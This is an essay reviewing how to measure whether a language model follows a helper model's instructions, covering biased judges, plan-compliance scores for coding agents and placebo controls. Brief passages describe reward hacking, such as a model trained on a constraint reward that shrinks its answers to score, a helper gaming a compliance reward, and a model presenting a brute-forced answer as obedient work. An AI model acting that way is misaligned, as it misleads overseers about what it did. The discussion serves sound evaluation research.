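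Programs give the same verdict every time, but they check only a proxy for whether an instruction was followed. A search for the word "sorted" would flag a comment that mentions sorting and miss a sorting routine from an outside library. Parsing the code avoids the first error but only some cases of the second. The larger limitation is that many of a helper's instructions resemble "look for a quantity that stays fixed", and no simple script can recognise that in a page of reasoning. Scoring only the checkable directives might also make following look better or worse than it is, depending on which directives are checkable. Reporting each kind of directive separately helps, because an overall following score can hide losses on particular constraints, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns.

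People can judge whether a model followed instructions that programs can't check, but this costs much more and requires a definition of following. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), human raters and a language model agreed less on instruction following than on other criteria. Much of the disagreement came from 176 cases that the people rated as weak following and the model rated as strong. Typically, the prompt was something like "Explain a belief", and the text defined what a belief is. The model counted this as relevant, while the raters thought it failed to do what the prompt asked. Excluding this pattern, agreement was close to the level for the other criteria. A written rule for such cases would have settled most of them.

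People are also poor at noticing missing steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 adults to grade solutions to school-level maths problems. Participants caught 74.5% of the solutions that had a right answer but flawed reasoning, but did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step. Someone scoring a five-step instruction could easily credit the core model with a step it skipped. The participants were members of the public, so experts might do better.

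### Judges that see the answer

A language model is the practical choice of judge for free-form instructions, but it may be more likely to mark an instruction as followed when it can tell that the core model's answer is correct. F then partly measures Y, and the two scores are no longer separate.

Sun and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this kind of error. They took maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning by removing a premise, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or replacing the argument with a circular one, but left the final answer unchanged. They asked nine reasoning models to grade the results. The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they graded well when answer and reasoning were both good or both bad. When the answer was right but the reasoning was damaged, GPT-5 graded correctly 51.6% of the time and Claude Fable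 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%.

To test whether the final answer had led four open-weight models to accept damaged solutions, Sun and colleagues raised the final number in those solutions by one. The models reversed their verdicts on 50.5% to 87.3% of these solutions, even though the reasoning was unchanged. The graders' written reasoning also suggested that the answer influenced them, since many solved the problem first, found that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up a justification for it.

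Judging whether reasoning is valid differs from judging whether it follows an instruction, and some of these flaws are subtle, so the error may not be the same size when judging whether instructions were followed. To see how an error of that size would affect the four cells, suppose a judge wrongly marks half of helper B's 602 "did not follow, right" tasks as followed and makes no other mistakes.

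| Helper B | e | v | u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| As the judge scores it | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The following rate doubles, and v is now higher than u. The helper therefore appears to give useful instructions, even though its core model mostly succeeds without it. Checking the identity does not reveal the labeling errors, because the identity holds whether or not the labels are correct.

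Telling a judge the outcome also changes its scores when it has a long record of work to read. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the quality of 1,255 attempts by coding agents to write a test that exposes a known bug. Yan and colleagues knew whether each test detected the bug, but the judges did not. The researchers measured the ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success is rated higher than a randomly chosen failure. Telling their largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, how the submitted test had behaved on the faulty code raised its AUC on the same attempts by 0.103. Showing the judge the reference solution, or removing the raw output of the agent's tools, had no effect distinguishable from zero.

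A higher AUC is useful for predicting success, but for F it means the outcome has contaminated the rating, which is meant to describe how the agent worked. The study rated general quality rather than following, but it still gives a good reason to hide the outcome from whoever scores following.

The choice of judge also affects the measured following rate. *ComplexIF* (2026) scores some constraints with programs and others with language models, and examines how measured performance changes with the judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), language models agreed strongly with human majority votes on simple checks, such as whether a coding agent had read a certain file, but struggled to judge instruction following, which required tracking every action through a long log. Researchers who publish a following rate should therefore name the judge and state what information it had access to.

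### Liang and colleagues' four labels

The adherence check by Liang and colleagues comes nearest to measuring F for strategies of the kind a helper might write. Their prompt gives a judge the problem, one strategy and the model's reasoning, and asks for one of four labels:

- *Correctly executed*: the model applied the strategy, made no errors in doing so, and the strategy contributed to the solution.
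- *Attempted but incorrect*: the model tried to apply the strategy but misapplied it or made a logical error.
- *Mentioned only*: the strategy appears in name, with no real use of it.
- *Not used*: there is no sign of the strategy.

The prompt sensibly warns the judge against matching keywords and requires a direct quotation as evidence. The third label is particularly useful because reasoning models often consider an approach in a sentence and then drop it.

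Liang and colleagues applied the check to 100 problems from their held-out set. Three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each wrote one solution per problem with up to five strategies as hints, and GPT-5.1 labelled how each strategy was used. The researchers then reduced the labels to yes or no, counting only correct execution as yes. Solutions with right answers had more correctly executed strategies than solutions with wrong answers, and were much more likely to have at least one. The difference grew with model size. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works because models carry out the strategies, not because the prompt is longer.

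Their protocol counts a strategy as correctly executed only if it "substantively contributes to a valid solution", so success is part of the criterion for execution. Read strictly, this means a wrong solution can't contain a correctly executed strategy. The judge may have been more lenient, but because of this criterion, some association between execution and right answers would appear even if following the strategy had no effect on success.

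The definition leaves no tasks in the cell where the core model followed the instructions but got the answer wrong. The second row of the pens table, which contains a multiplication error, would probably get the label "attempted but incorrect". So would a response that faithfully follows a bad instruction to multiply 20 by $3. Applied strictly to helper A, the criterion moves all 135 followed-but-wrong tasks into the "did not follow" group. The following rate drops from 0.90 to 0.765, which is the share of tasks where the core model both followed the instructions and got the answer right. The value of v rises to 1, and u falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

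Counting a solution as following the hints if it uses at least one of the five is also lenient. A model with an independent 30% chance of using each hint would use at least one 83% of the time. Many of the hints are standard moves, such as case analysis, that a model might well make unprompted, so the check needs a comparison with solutions written without hints.

The four labels are worth keeping, except that "attempted but incorrect" should be split in two. It currently covers both cases where the core model followed the instruction but made a mistake (F = 1) and cases where it did something else but its output included a claim of following the instruction (F = 0).

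### A rubric that hides the answer

A better procedure would define following without reference to success and hide the outcome from the judge. The procedure proposed below combines lessons from the studies above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Before the core model runs, split the instruction into separate directives and write down what would count as following each one.
2. Delete the final answer from the core model's work, along with any later sentence that repeats it. For code, where the program is itself the output, withhold the test results.
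3. Give the judge the directive and the edited work. Withhold the answer key and, if the directive makes sense without it, the problem.
4. Ask for one of three verdicts (followed, departed or cannot tell) and a quoted line as evidence. Slips made while following count as followed, and so does faithful execution of a bad directive.
5. Score Y separately, and combine the two scores only when both are final.

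Deleting the final answers makes the first two rows of the pens table identical ("20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 × $3 ="), so the judge can't favor the one that was right. The third row still clearly departs from the instruction, because it works out the price of one pen.

*OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) already uses a similar arrangement to score how models reason about images that contain text. Its judge, GPT-5.4, receives the model's reasoning without the final-answer line, the correct answer or the model's score. It then answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning goes in the required direction and whether it invents any facts. On 300 pieces of reasoning, three human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.860, and the judge agreed with the human majority at 0.873. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.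 Some of the reasoning that met the criteria still ended in a wrong answer, as one would expect if the score measures something other than success.

This is encouraging, but it shows only that a judge can do this kind of job well without the final answer. The experiment did not compare this judge with one that could see the answer. The judge also received reference reasoning steps, from which it could often have inferred the answer.

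Hiding the answer from the judge only partly helps. Sun and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves, and a judge that has done so can recognise correct work from its intermediate results. The third step of the proposal withholds the problem to prevent this, but that won't always be possible, because a directive such as "start with the smaller of the two numbers" is meaningless without the numbers.

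Two easy tests would show how much bias remains. The first repeats Sun and colleagues' swap by showing the judge the same unedited work twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. If its verdicts on following change, the judge is responding to the answer and the deletions are necessary. The second adds cases where it is already known whether the core model followed the instruction, including right answers it reached by some other method and wrong answers it reached by obeying a bad instruction.

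A sample of human labels then allows a correction. Let h be the share of truly followed instructions that the judge marks as followed, and f the share of ignored ones that it also marks as followed. The judge's following rate is then e · h + (1 − e) · f, which rearranges to

e = (judge's rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the judge marks instructions as followed in 95% of cases where they were followed (h = 0.95) and 40% of cases where they were not (f = 0.40). If it reports an overall following rate of 0.565, the true rate is (0.565 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.30. Because a judge may be more lenient when the answer is right, h and f should be estimated separately for right and wrong answers, with enough human-labelled examples of both followed and unfollowed instructions in each group. The correction becomes unreliable as f approaches h, because the judge then barely distinguishes followed from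 unfollowed instructions.

### Reasoning that the API does not show

All of these methods require access to the part of the model's work that the instruction applies to. Many current models produce a long reasoning trace before they answer, and an API may return only the answer or a summary of the trace. F may then be impossible to score for an instruction about how to think, although it can still be scored for an instruction about the output, such as a word limit.

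A model's reasoning trace can differ greatly from its answer. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with a rule such as "use no commas", "write only in capitals" or "stay under a word limit". The rule applied to the reasoning trace in one condition and to the written response in the other. On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of responses and 15.6% of traces. None of them kept a trace entirely in capitals or in the data format JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON in 75% of its responses. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5. It exceeded the limit in its first sentence and then answered 15, so a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell that it had broken the rule.

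Even 15.6% may overstate how often the model follows the instructions. Kwon and colleagues set the word limits at a length that GPT-OSS-120B's traces met 20% of the time with no rule, so some compliance would occur by accident. The unprompted following rate measures this accidental compliance, and a following rate means little without it.

*ReasonIF* left out closed models such as Claude, which are the models helpers are meant to steer, because their APIs did not provide the necessary reasoning traces as of October 2025. Its rules also concern the form of the reasoning, not its method. A model that ignores a ban on commas might still try small cases first when an instruction recommends it. But the gap between traces and responses means that a tidy written solution is weak evidence of the thinking that preceded it. A core model could find an answer by brute force and then present it using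 the method the helper asked for.

Summaries of a model's reasoning help a little. Sun and colleagues used them to study how closed models graded solutions, but noted that a model's stated reasoning need not match its actual computation, especially in summary. Asking the core model to write out its intermediate results lets evaluators check more of the instruction, but only against what the model wrote.

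Keeping "cannot tell" as a separate verdict and reporting a range avoids guessing about the unclear cases. If a judge finds that the core model followed 50 instructions out of 100, departed from 20 and left no evidence either way on 30, the share of instructions followed is between 0.50 and 0.80. Dropping the 30 would give 0.71, which is right only if the core model followed instructions at the same rate in the unclear cases as in the others.

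## Scoring plan-following when the core model takes many steps

Actions are easier to observe than reasoning. A core model working as an agent may open files, run commands and edit code over dozens of steps. The surrounding program logs each action, so an evaluator can compare the log with the instruction. But a single yes-or-no verdict no longer describes the result well, because the agent may carry out three steps of a plan, skip the fourth, take the fifth too early and add two of its own.

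*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured plan-following in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test a code repository. People, not a trained helper, wrote the plan, and it stayed the same in the prompt for every task. The results therefore concern only how closely the core model follows a long instruction when nothing forces it to.

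Each task is a real bug report from GitHub, and a run succeeds if it resolves the issue. The researchers used 31 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro and 497 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out three that no model solved. They tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, under eight versions of the plan. The total is ten runs for each model and task, which is consistent with three runs using the standard plan and one using each of the other seven.

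### From actions to phases

The standard plan has four phases:

- *Navigate*: find and read the files that matter.
- *Reproduce*: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- *Patch*: edit the code to fix the bug.
- *Validate*: run the new test again and write others to check the fix.

A rule-based program assigns each action in the log to a phase. Opening a file or listing a directory counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests has its own category outside the plan, and checks of the computing environment go into a general category. When the agent runs Python code directly, the program checks it for signs of a test, such as assertions or testing libraries.

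To check the program, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing its labels. Agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99 (Fleiss' kappa). The sample was probably easy, though. It took the first action of each phase from 20 runs for each of four models, which gives 320 only if every sampled run contained all four phases. Three of the models often skipped reproduction, so the sample seems to have favoured complete runs. It also included no actions from outside the plan. The check supports the labels in clear cases but doesn't show how often the program misses a phase or mistakes an existing test for a new one.

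The labels describe only the kind of action, not its quality, which is appropriate for measuring whether the model followed the plan. For example, writing a new test counts as reproduction even if the test fails to reproduce the bug.

### Three ratios and their mean

Liu and colleagues compute three ratios for each run:

phase compliance = plan phases that appear in the run / phases in the plan

order compliance = longest series of phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan

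phase fidelity = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase that appear)

The overall score is their geometric mean:

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

The paper illustrates the ratios with two faulty runs. In one, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, read the code in steps 5 to 7, first patched at step 8 and first validated at step 10. The plan's order is read, reproduce, patch, validate, so the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence of that list is 1, 8, 10, which makes order compliance 3/4. In the other run, the agent read files for three steps, patched the code at the fourth and submitted. The table adds a compliant run and an invented one that follows the whole plan and also runs the project's existing tests.

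| Run | Phases | Order | Fidelity | Plan compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases, in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproduces before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skips reproduction and validation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, plus existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

No term in the score uses task success, so any correlation between compliance and success is a finding rather than a result of how the score is defined. The adherence labels of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, had success built into them. The score works as a graded version of F that can be used alongside Y in the four-cell record.

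A skipped phase lowers two of the three ratios, because an absent phase can't be in order either, so omissions lower the score more than swaps do. Fidelity counts each kind of phase only once, so running the existing tests, which aren't in the standard plan, lowers it equally whether the model runs them once or fifty times. Running these tests accounts for most of what Devstral-small lost. In the setting with reminders, its resolved runs averaged 0.99 for phases, 0.99 for order and 0.80 for fidelity, or 0.92 overall. Yet Liu and colleagues consider running existing tests useful and call the standard plan incomplete without it.

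### Compliance and success

Under the standard plan, resolved runs were more compliant than unresolved ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). The difference was in the same direction for DeepSeek-V3 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unresolved runs were slightly more compliant, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.285).

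Task difficulty seems to explain GPT-5 mini's pattern. On easy issues, where the bug report often shows where the bug is, the model tended to skip reproduction and go straight to the patch. On hard issues, it followed the plan more closely and failed more often. The model was mostly saving effort on issues that didn't need every step, but someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the plan was harmful.

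DeepSeek-R1's result may have a similarly mundane cause. In some of the other plan settings, the model often wrote malformed tool calls until SWE-agent ended the run. This happened on 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when it asked for a closing summary. A run that ends early covers few phases and fixes nothing, so crashes alone would make compliance and success correlate. However, compliance under the standard plan correlated only weakly (r of at most 0.2) with the size and complexity of the runs, so the score doesn't simply measure how much an agent did.

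Results also vary a lot by chance. Over three runs with the same standard plan, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome each time on 401 of the 497 tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. A difference of a few tasks between plan settings is therefore weak evidence that the plan caused it.

### Changing the plan

The other seven settings remove the plan, alter it or repeat it.

| Change | What the agents did | Issues resolved |
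|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept to the four phases; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models |
| Reproduction left out | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug anyway | Fewer for all four |
| Validation left out | Several models still validated at times | Many fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | DeepSeek-V3 covered under 60% of the phases | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; a larger drop for the DeepSeek models |
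| Summary added at the end | Little change for three models | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1's crashes |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced first | DeepSeek-V3 rose from 191 to 196; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell |
| Reminder every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others were similar | More for all four |

The first row matters most for interpreting a compliance score because runs without a plan can serve as the control. Devstral-small mostly kept to the four phases even without a plan, so its high compliance is weak evidence that the plan steered it. The DeepSeek models complied less but lost more when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can help an agent that doesn't fully follow it, perhaps by keeping its reasoning on the task.

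GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan omitted only the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. The omission apparently led both models to skip that phase. This is better evidence of the plan's influence than high compliance with the standard plan, because the agents departed from their default behavior.

It also helps explain one of the paper's main conclusions, that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini performed much worse without the validation phase because it uses that phase to catch and correct wrong patches. DeepSeek-R1's collapse is weaker evidence because so many of its runs ended in malformed tool calls. The practical risk for a helper is writing an instruction that is correct but omits a step the core model would have taken unaided.

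Following the full plan sometimes caused the failure. Without a plan, the models resolved between 11 and 34 issues that they had failed with it, and between 4 and 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the model had written a reproduction test as the plan instructed, got the test wrong, and then kept patching the code to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the model may have remembered some of these patches from its training data.

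When the plan is reordered, an agent that ignores the new order can score higher than one that follows it. The reordered plan was to navigate, patch, reproduce and then validate. Under the rules above, however, a new test counts as reproduction only before the first code edit, and the paper describes no separate rule for this setting. An agent that followed the plan perfectly would therefore have its reproduction test labelled as validation, appear to skip a phase, and score 0.83. An agent that ignored the new order and reproduced first would score 1 for phases and 0.75 for order, which gives 0.91. The finding that Devstral-small overrode the new order still holds, because its log shows tests before the patch.

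Reminders were the only change that helped every model, probably because an early instruction loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up. A helper that writes to the core model every few actions also reminds it of the task, so some of the helper's benefit may come from repetition rather than new advice. Resending the old instruction on the same schedule would show how much repetition contributes.

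On SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13% on average. The models spent most of their effort there on repeated navigation and patching, and the DeepSeek models often never reached validation. This result covers only 31 of the benchmark's 266 Python tasks, the ones that at least one of the models could solve with the standard plan. Selecting tasks this way removed the hardest ones, where compliance may have been lower, and it favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

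### Plans that agents write for themselves

A fixed list of phases suits a fixed plan, but a helper writes a different instruction for each task, so a scorer has to match free-form steps to actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, where agents wrote their own plans. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified.

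The agent first chose one of four kinds of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. A *sequential* plan allows revision after each step, a *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, and a *search* plan consists of up to four alternatives that the agent tries separately before a judge picks the best attempt. The researchers then compared three conditions:

1. The agent works with no plan, in a loop called ReAct: reason, take one action, look at the result, repeat.
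2. The agent writes a plan, and the same loop runs with the plan in its prompt.
3. The agent chooses a kind of plan, and a program built for that kind controls the order of the work.

The second condition is closest to a helper's situation, because the plan is only text that the model may or may not follow. A rule-based verifier matched each declared step to the actions in the log. It allowed extra actions between steps but passed a run only if it found every scorable step in the declared order. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

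| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Either way, most agents on those benchmarks departed from plans they had just written.

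Oota and colleagues stress that longer plans fared worse. Much of this decline occurs because a plan counts as preserved only if every step is. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 preserved 31.5% of plans with four or five steps. If it preserved each step with the same fixed probability, about 19% of plans with six or seven steps would survive intact, close to the measured 17.9%. The decline on Mind2Web therefore doesn't indicate that the model preserves each step less reliably in longer plans. The decline on ALFWorld may indicate this, since the same calculation predicts 23% for Qwen3.6 and only 9.5% survived.

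The verifier's verdicts are also uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the verifier agreed with them at kappas of only 0.31 and 0.34. They agreed with each other at only 0.35, so the question itself is ambiguous. In one run, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa, then find a second pillow and put it there too. The agent took the first pillow, tried to take the second from the same armchair, and only then went to the sofa. It later returned for the second pillow. All the planned steps occur in order if extra actions are allowed, but a reasonable observer could object that the agent reached for the second pillow too soon. Liu and colleagues obtained their kappa of 0.99 on a much easier question, the category of a single action.

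### Adherence under a step limit

Oota and colleagues separately measure *adherence*, the share of a plan's executable parts that the agent completed within its budget of 24 environment steps. They report adherence for the third condition, where a program controls the order. The next table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, with adherence from one set of runs and success averaged over three.

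| Kind of plan | Parts planned | Parts completed | Adherence | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 4.79 | 1.41 | 0.30 | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.00 | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical | 13.65 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 44.2% |
| Search | 3.26 | 3.02 | 0.93 | 40.0% |

Hierarchical plans had the lowest adherence and the highest success, and the same was true for Qwen3.6. This doesn't mean that ignoring a plan helps, because a plan with nearly 14 parts is hard to finish in 24 steps, and the agent may fix the bug before it gets to the end. The perfect score for sequential plans is equally uninformative, because an agent that rewrites the rest of its plan after every step can always end up with a plan it has completed. On ALFWorld, where the step limit was less of an obstacle, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans were about as long but reached an adherence of 0.81.

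An agent that follows the first six steps of a ten-step instruction and then runs out of budget gets an adherence score of 0.6, the same as an agent that reaches all ten steps and ignores four. Evaluators should therefore record steps the agent didn't reach separately from steps it departed from, and report the fraction of reached steps that it followed. This distinction would also have helped with DeepSeek-R1's crashes.

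Putting the plan in the prompt did little for success. DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% without a plan to 48.0% with one, and on SWE-bench it fell from 38.4% to 36.0%. When a program controlled the work, search plans reached 91.8% on ALFWorld. Search gets several attempts at each task, but three independent attempts without a plan, with the same judge choosing among them, reached only 52.6%. A helper's instruction might likewise have more effect if the surrounding program passed it on one step at a time, but much of the credit for following the instruction would then belong to the program. The paper treats step order as guaranteed when a program controls the work and doesn't measure it.

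### Using a judge to score adherence

A language model can compare any plan with any run, without a list of phases or matching rules. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges, each scoring one aspect of an agent's work. For plan adherence, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to copy out the plan and any later revisions, list each departure, and then give a score from 0 to 3. A skipped step counts against the agent even if the final output doesn't suffer. The researchers tested the judges on 117 runs of a web-research agent in which experts had already marked the errors.

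On the held-out half of the runs, the judge's scores, grouped into three levels, matched a human's 86% of the time (kappa of 0.77). Liu and colleagues object that such scoring is costly and potentially unstable. The objection about instability looks weak here, since five repetitions of the judge agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A more serious problem is that the judge doesn't cleanly separate failures to follow the plan from other errors. Annotators marked 281 errors in the test runs and classed 65 of them as adherence errors. The judge caught 89% of those 65, with a precision of 52%. Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to genuine errors that the annotators missed. But their published accuracy of 78.7% fits a count over only the 281 marked errors. In that count, the judge correctly flagged 58 adherence errors and mislabeled 53 real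 errors of other kinds, such as badly formed tool calls, as adherence errors.

The rubric's wording may contribute to this. The top score requires the agent to have completed each step "correctly and in entirety", so a slip in carrying out a step can count as not following it. The judge also reads the whole run, including the final answer, and the paper doesn't test whether a right answer makes the judge more lenient. Oota and colleagues improved on this when they adapted the rubric. Their prompt states that an agent may faithfully follow a poor plan, and it tells the judge not to infer that a step was completed just because the task succeeded.

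| | Liu and colleagues | Oota and colleagues' verifier | Jia and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Kinds of action with a fixed list of phases | Each declared step with the log | The whole plan with the whole run |
| Partial credit | Yes | No | Yes, from 0 to 3 |
| A departure with a good reason | Lowers the score | Fails the run if a step is missing or out of order | Can be excused |
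| Agreement with people | 0.99, on single actions | 0.31 and 0.34, on whole runs | 0.77, on whole runs |
| A new instruction for every task | Needs a new list of phases | Works with matching rules for each environment | Works as it is |

The kappas in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Jia and colleagues did not use their adherence judge on coding runs because the agent never wrote down its plan. A helper's instructions are always recorded, so this problem doesn't arise. It would be sensible to use rules to score directives that name a recognisable action, such as running a test before editing, and a judge to score the rest.

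### A signal or a target

Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be "a process-level signal rather than a maximized objective". They would use it to monitor agents, to remind them of the plan when they drift from it, and as one part of the supervision during training. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training a coding agent on their compliance score alone, but other evidence mostly supports their conclusion.

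Their formula is easy to satisfy. An agent that opens one file, runs a trivial test, changes one line and runs the test again gets the maximum score of 1, even if the change has nothing to do with the bug. Models tend to learn such shortcuts in training. *LIFT* (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters using a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint in a prompt and almost nothing otherwise, regardless of whether the response answered the question. The median response shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 training steps. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. Under another reward in the same paper, which went beyond matching words and symbols, responses stayed above 380 words and none took this shortcut.

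Compliance can work well as part of a reward. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote procedures as logical rules about the order and content of an agent's tool calls, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness and a quarter similarity to a reference run. On procedures the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5.

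That result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because its tasks leave little room for conflict between following the plan and succeeding. The tools have names like "tool_a" and perform fixed arithmetic, so the agent gets the answer by carrying out the procedure. In bug-fixing, an agent can skip a phase of the plan and still succeed, or follow the plan and get stuck on a bad test. Even in the artificial tasks, a compliance score needs rules that require action, because a run that never searches satisfies a rule that every search must lead to a citation.

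Elkoussy and Perez found that strict enforcement also did badly. They tested a program that blocked tool calls that broke a rule. When the program gave a warning but let the agent repeat the call, compliance improved for five of seven models, and accuracy rose by about two points on average. When the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule, four of the seven models had their worst results of any setting, because the agents had no chance to recover.

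A helper can also raise compliance by changing the plan to fit what the core model already does, without changing the model's behaviour. None of these experiments covers this case. If the helper were rewarded only for compliance, it could tell Devstral-small to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, and score highly because that model mostly does this anyway.

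## Testing whether the instruction caused the result

To find out whether a helper's instructions change anything, an evaluator has to run the core model on the same tasks with the instructions replaced by something else. Each substitute tests a different explanation of the result.

| What replaces the helper's instruction | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The core model would have done the same unaided |
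| A generic instruction of equal length | Any extra text would have had the effect |
| The helper's instruction for another task | The style and format of the helper's writing had the effect |
| No core model: the helper answers alone | The helper solved the task itself |
| The same instruction without numbers and partial results | The core model copied part of the solution |
| An instruction to use a valid but unusual method | The core model follows only instructions that match its habits |
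| A harmless instruction that leads to a known different output | A right answer passes for obedience |

Most papers report the comparison with no instruction, which measures the uplift. Far fewer report the other comparisons. For example, the main experiments by Lingam and colleagues include no generic or mismatched instruction.

### Placebo instructions

Irrelevant text can change what a model does. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models answered questions after reading their own description of themselves. A score for how closely the answers matched each model's usual ones fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated text of the same length, about ocean currents or everyday scenes, lowered it to 0.954 or 0.943, so roughly half of the drop did not depend on what the description said. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text control because adding text to a prompt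 changes both its length and its content.

A good placebo prompt changes only the content under test. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) had small code models retry tasks they had failed, using a prompt that reported their errors. The placebo prompts kept the task and the layout but replaced the facts about the errors with filler. İşcan would credit the content only if the real prompt beat first the unaided model and then the placebos. On 40 hard tasks, with four attempts at each, the models passed the public tests on 10 tasks with the real prompt and on 12 with the filler. Forty tasks are too few to show that error reports are useless, and İşcan does not claim this. But without the placebo, any gain over the unaided model would have looked like a benefit of the error reports.

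A pilot run revealed that İşcan's first placebo also mistakenly left out the task itself, so the real prompt would have been certain to outperform it easily.

An instruction from another task is a stricter control for style, but it can lower accuracy and so make the helper look better than it is. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a four-billion-parameter model competition problems together with pieces of solutions to other problems. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model saw only the problem, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers repeated an answer from the unrelated text. Compared with that baseline, a helper whose instructions had no effect would appear to raise accuracy by about 16 points.

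*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) contains a real example of this. Models answered questions about images with a hint that restated the roles in the question, either correctly or swapped. Qwen3's accuracy was 9.2 points higher with correct hints than with swapped ones, but the whole difference came from the harm done by the swapped hints. Compared with no hint, swapped hints lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, while correct hints changed it by −1.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

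Mismatched text harms some models much more than others. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) reports a test of 15 reasoning models on maths questions that all of them could solve every time. Partway through each answer, the researchers inserted a passage that the same model had written for a different question. The models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of cases, but AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary maths benchmarks, recovered in only 33.4%. The passage was inserted into the model's own reasoning, where an API customer normally can't put text, so a mismatched instruction in the prompt may be easier to ignore. Still, it seems safest to compare the helper with whichever does better, no instruction or the generic one, and to use the mismatched instruction only as an extra check.

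### Separating guidance from leakage

The trained helper should also attempt each task alone. Suppose the core model scores 60% unaided and 72% with the helper. If the helper scores 71% by itself, the simplest explanation is that it solves the tasks and passes on the answers. A low solo score is less informative, because an instruction can contain one decisive step but not the whole solution.

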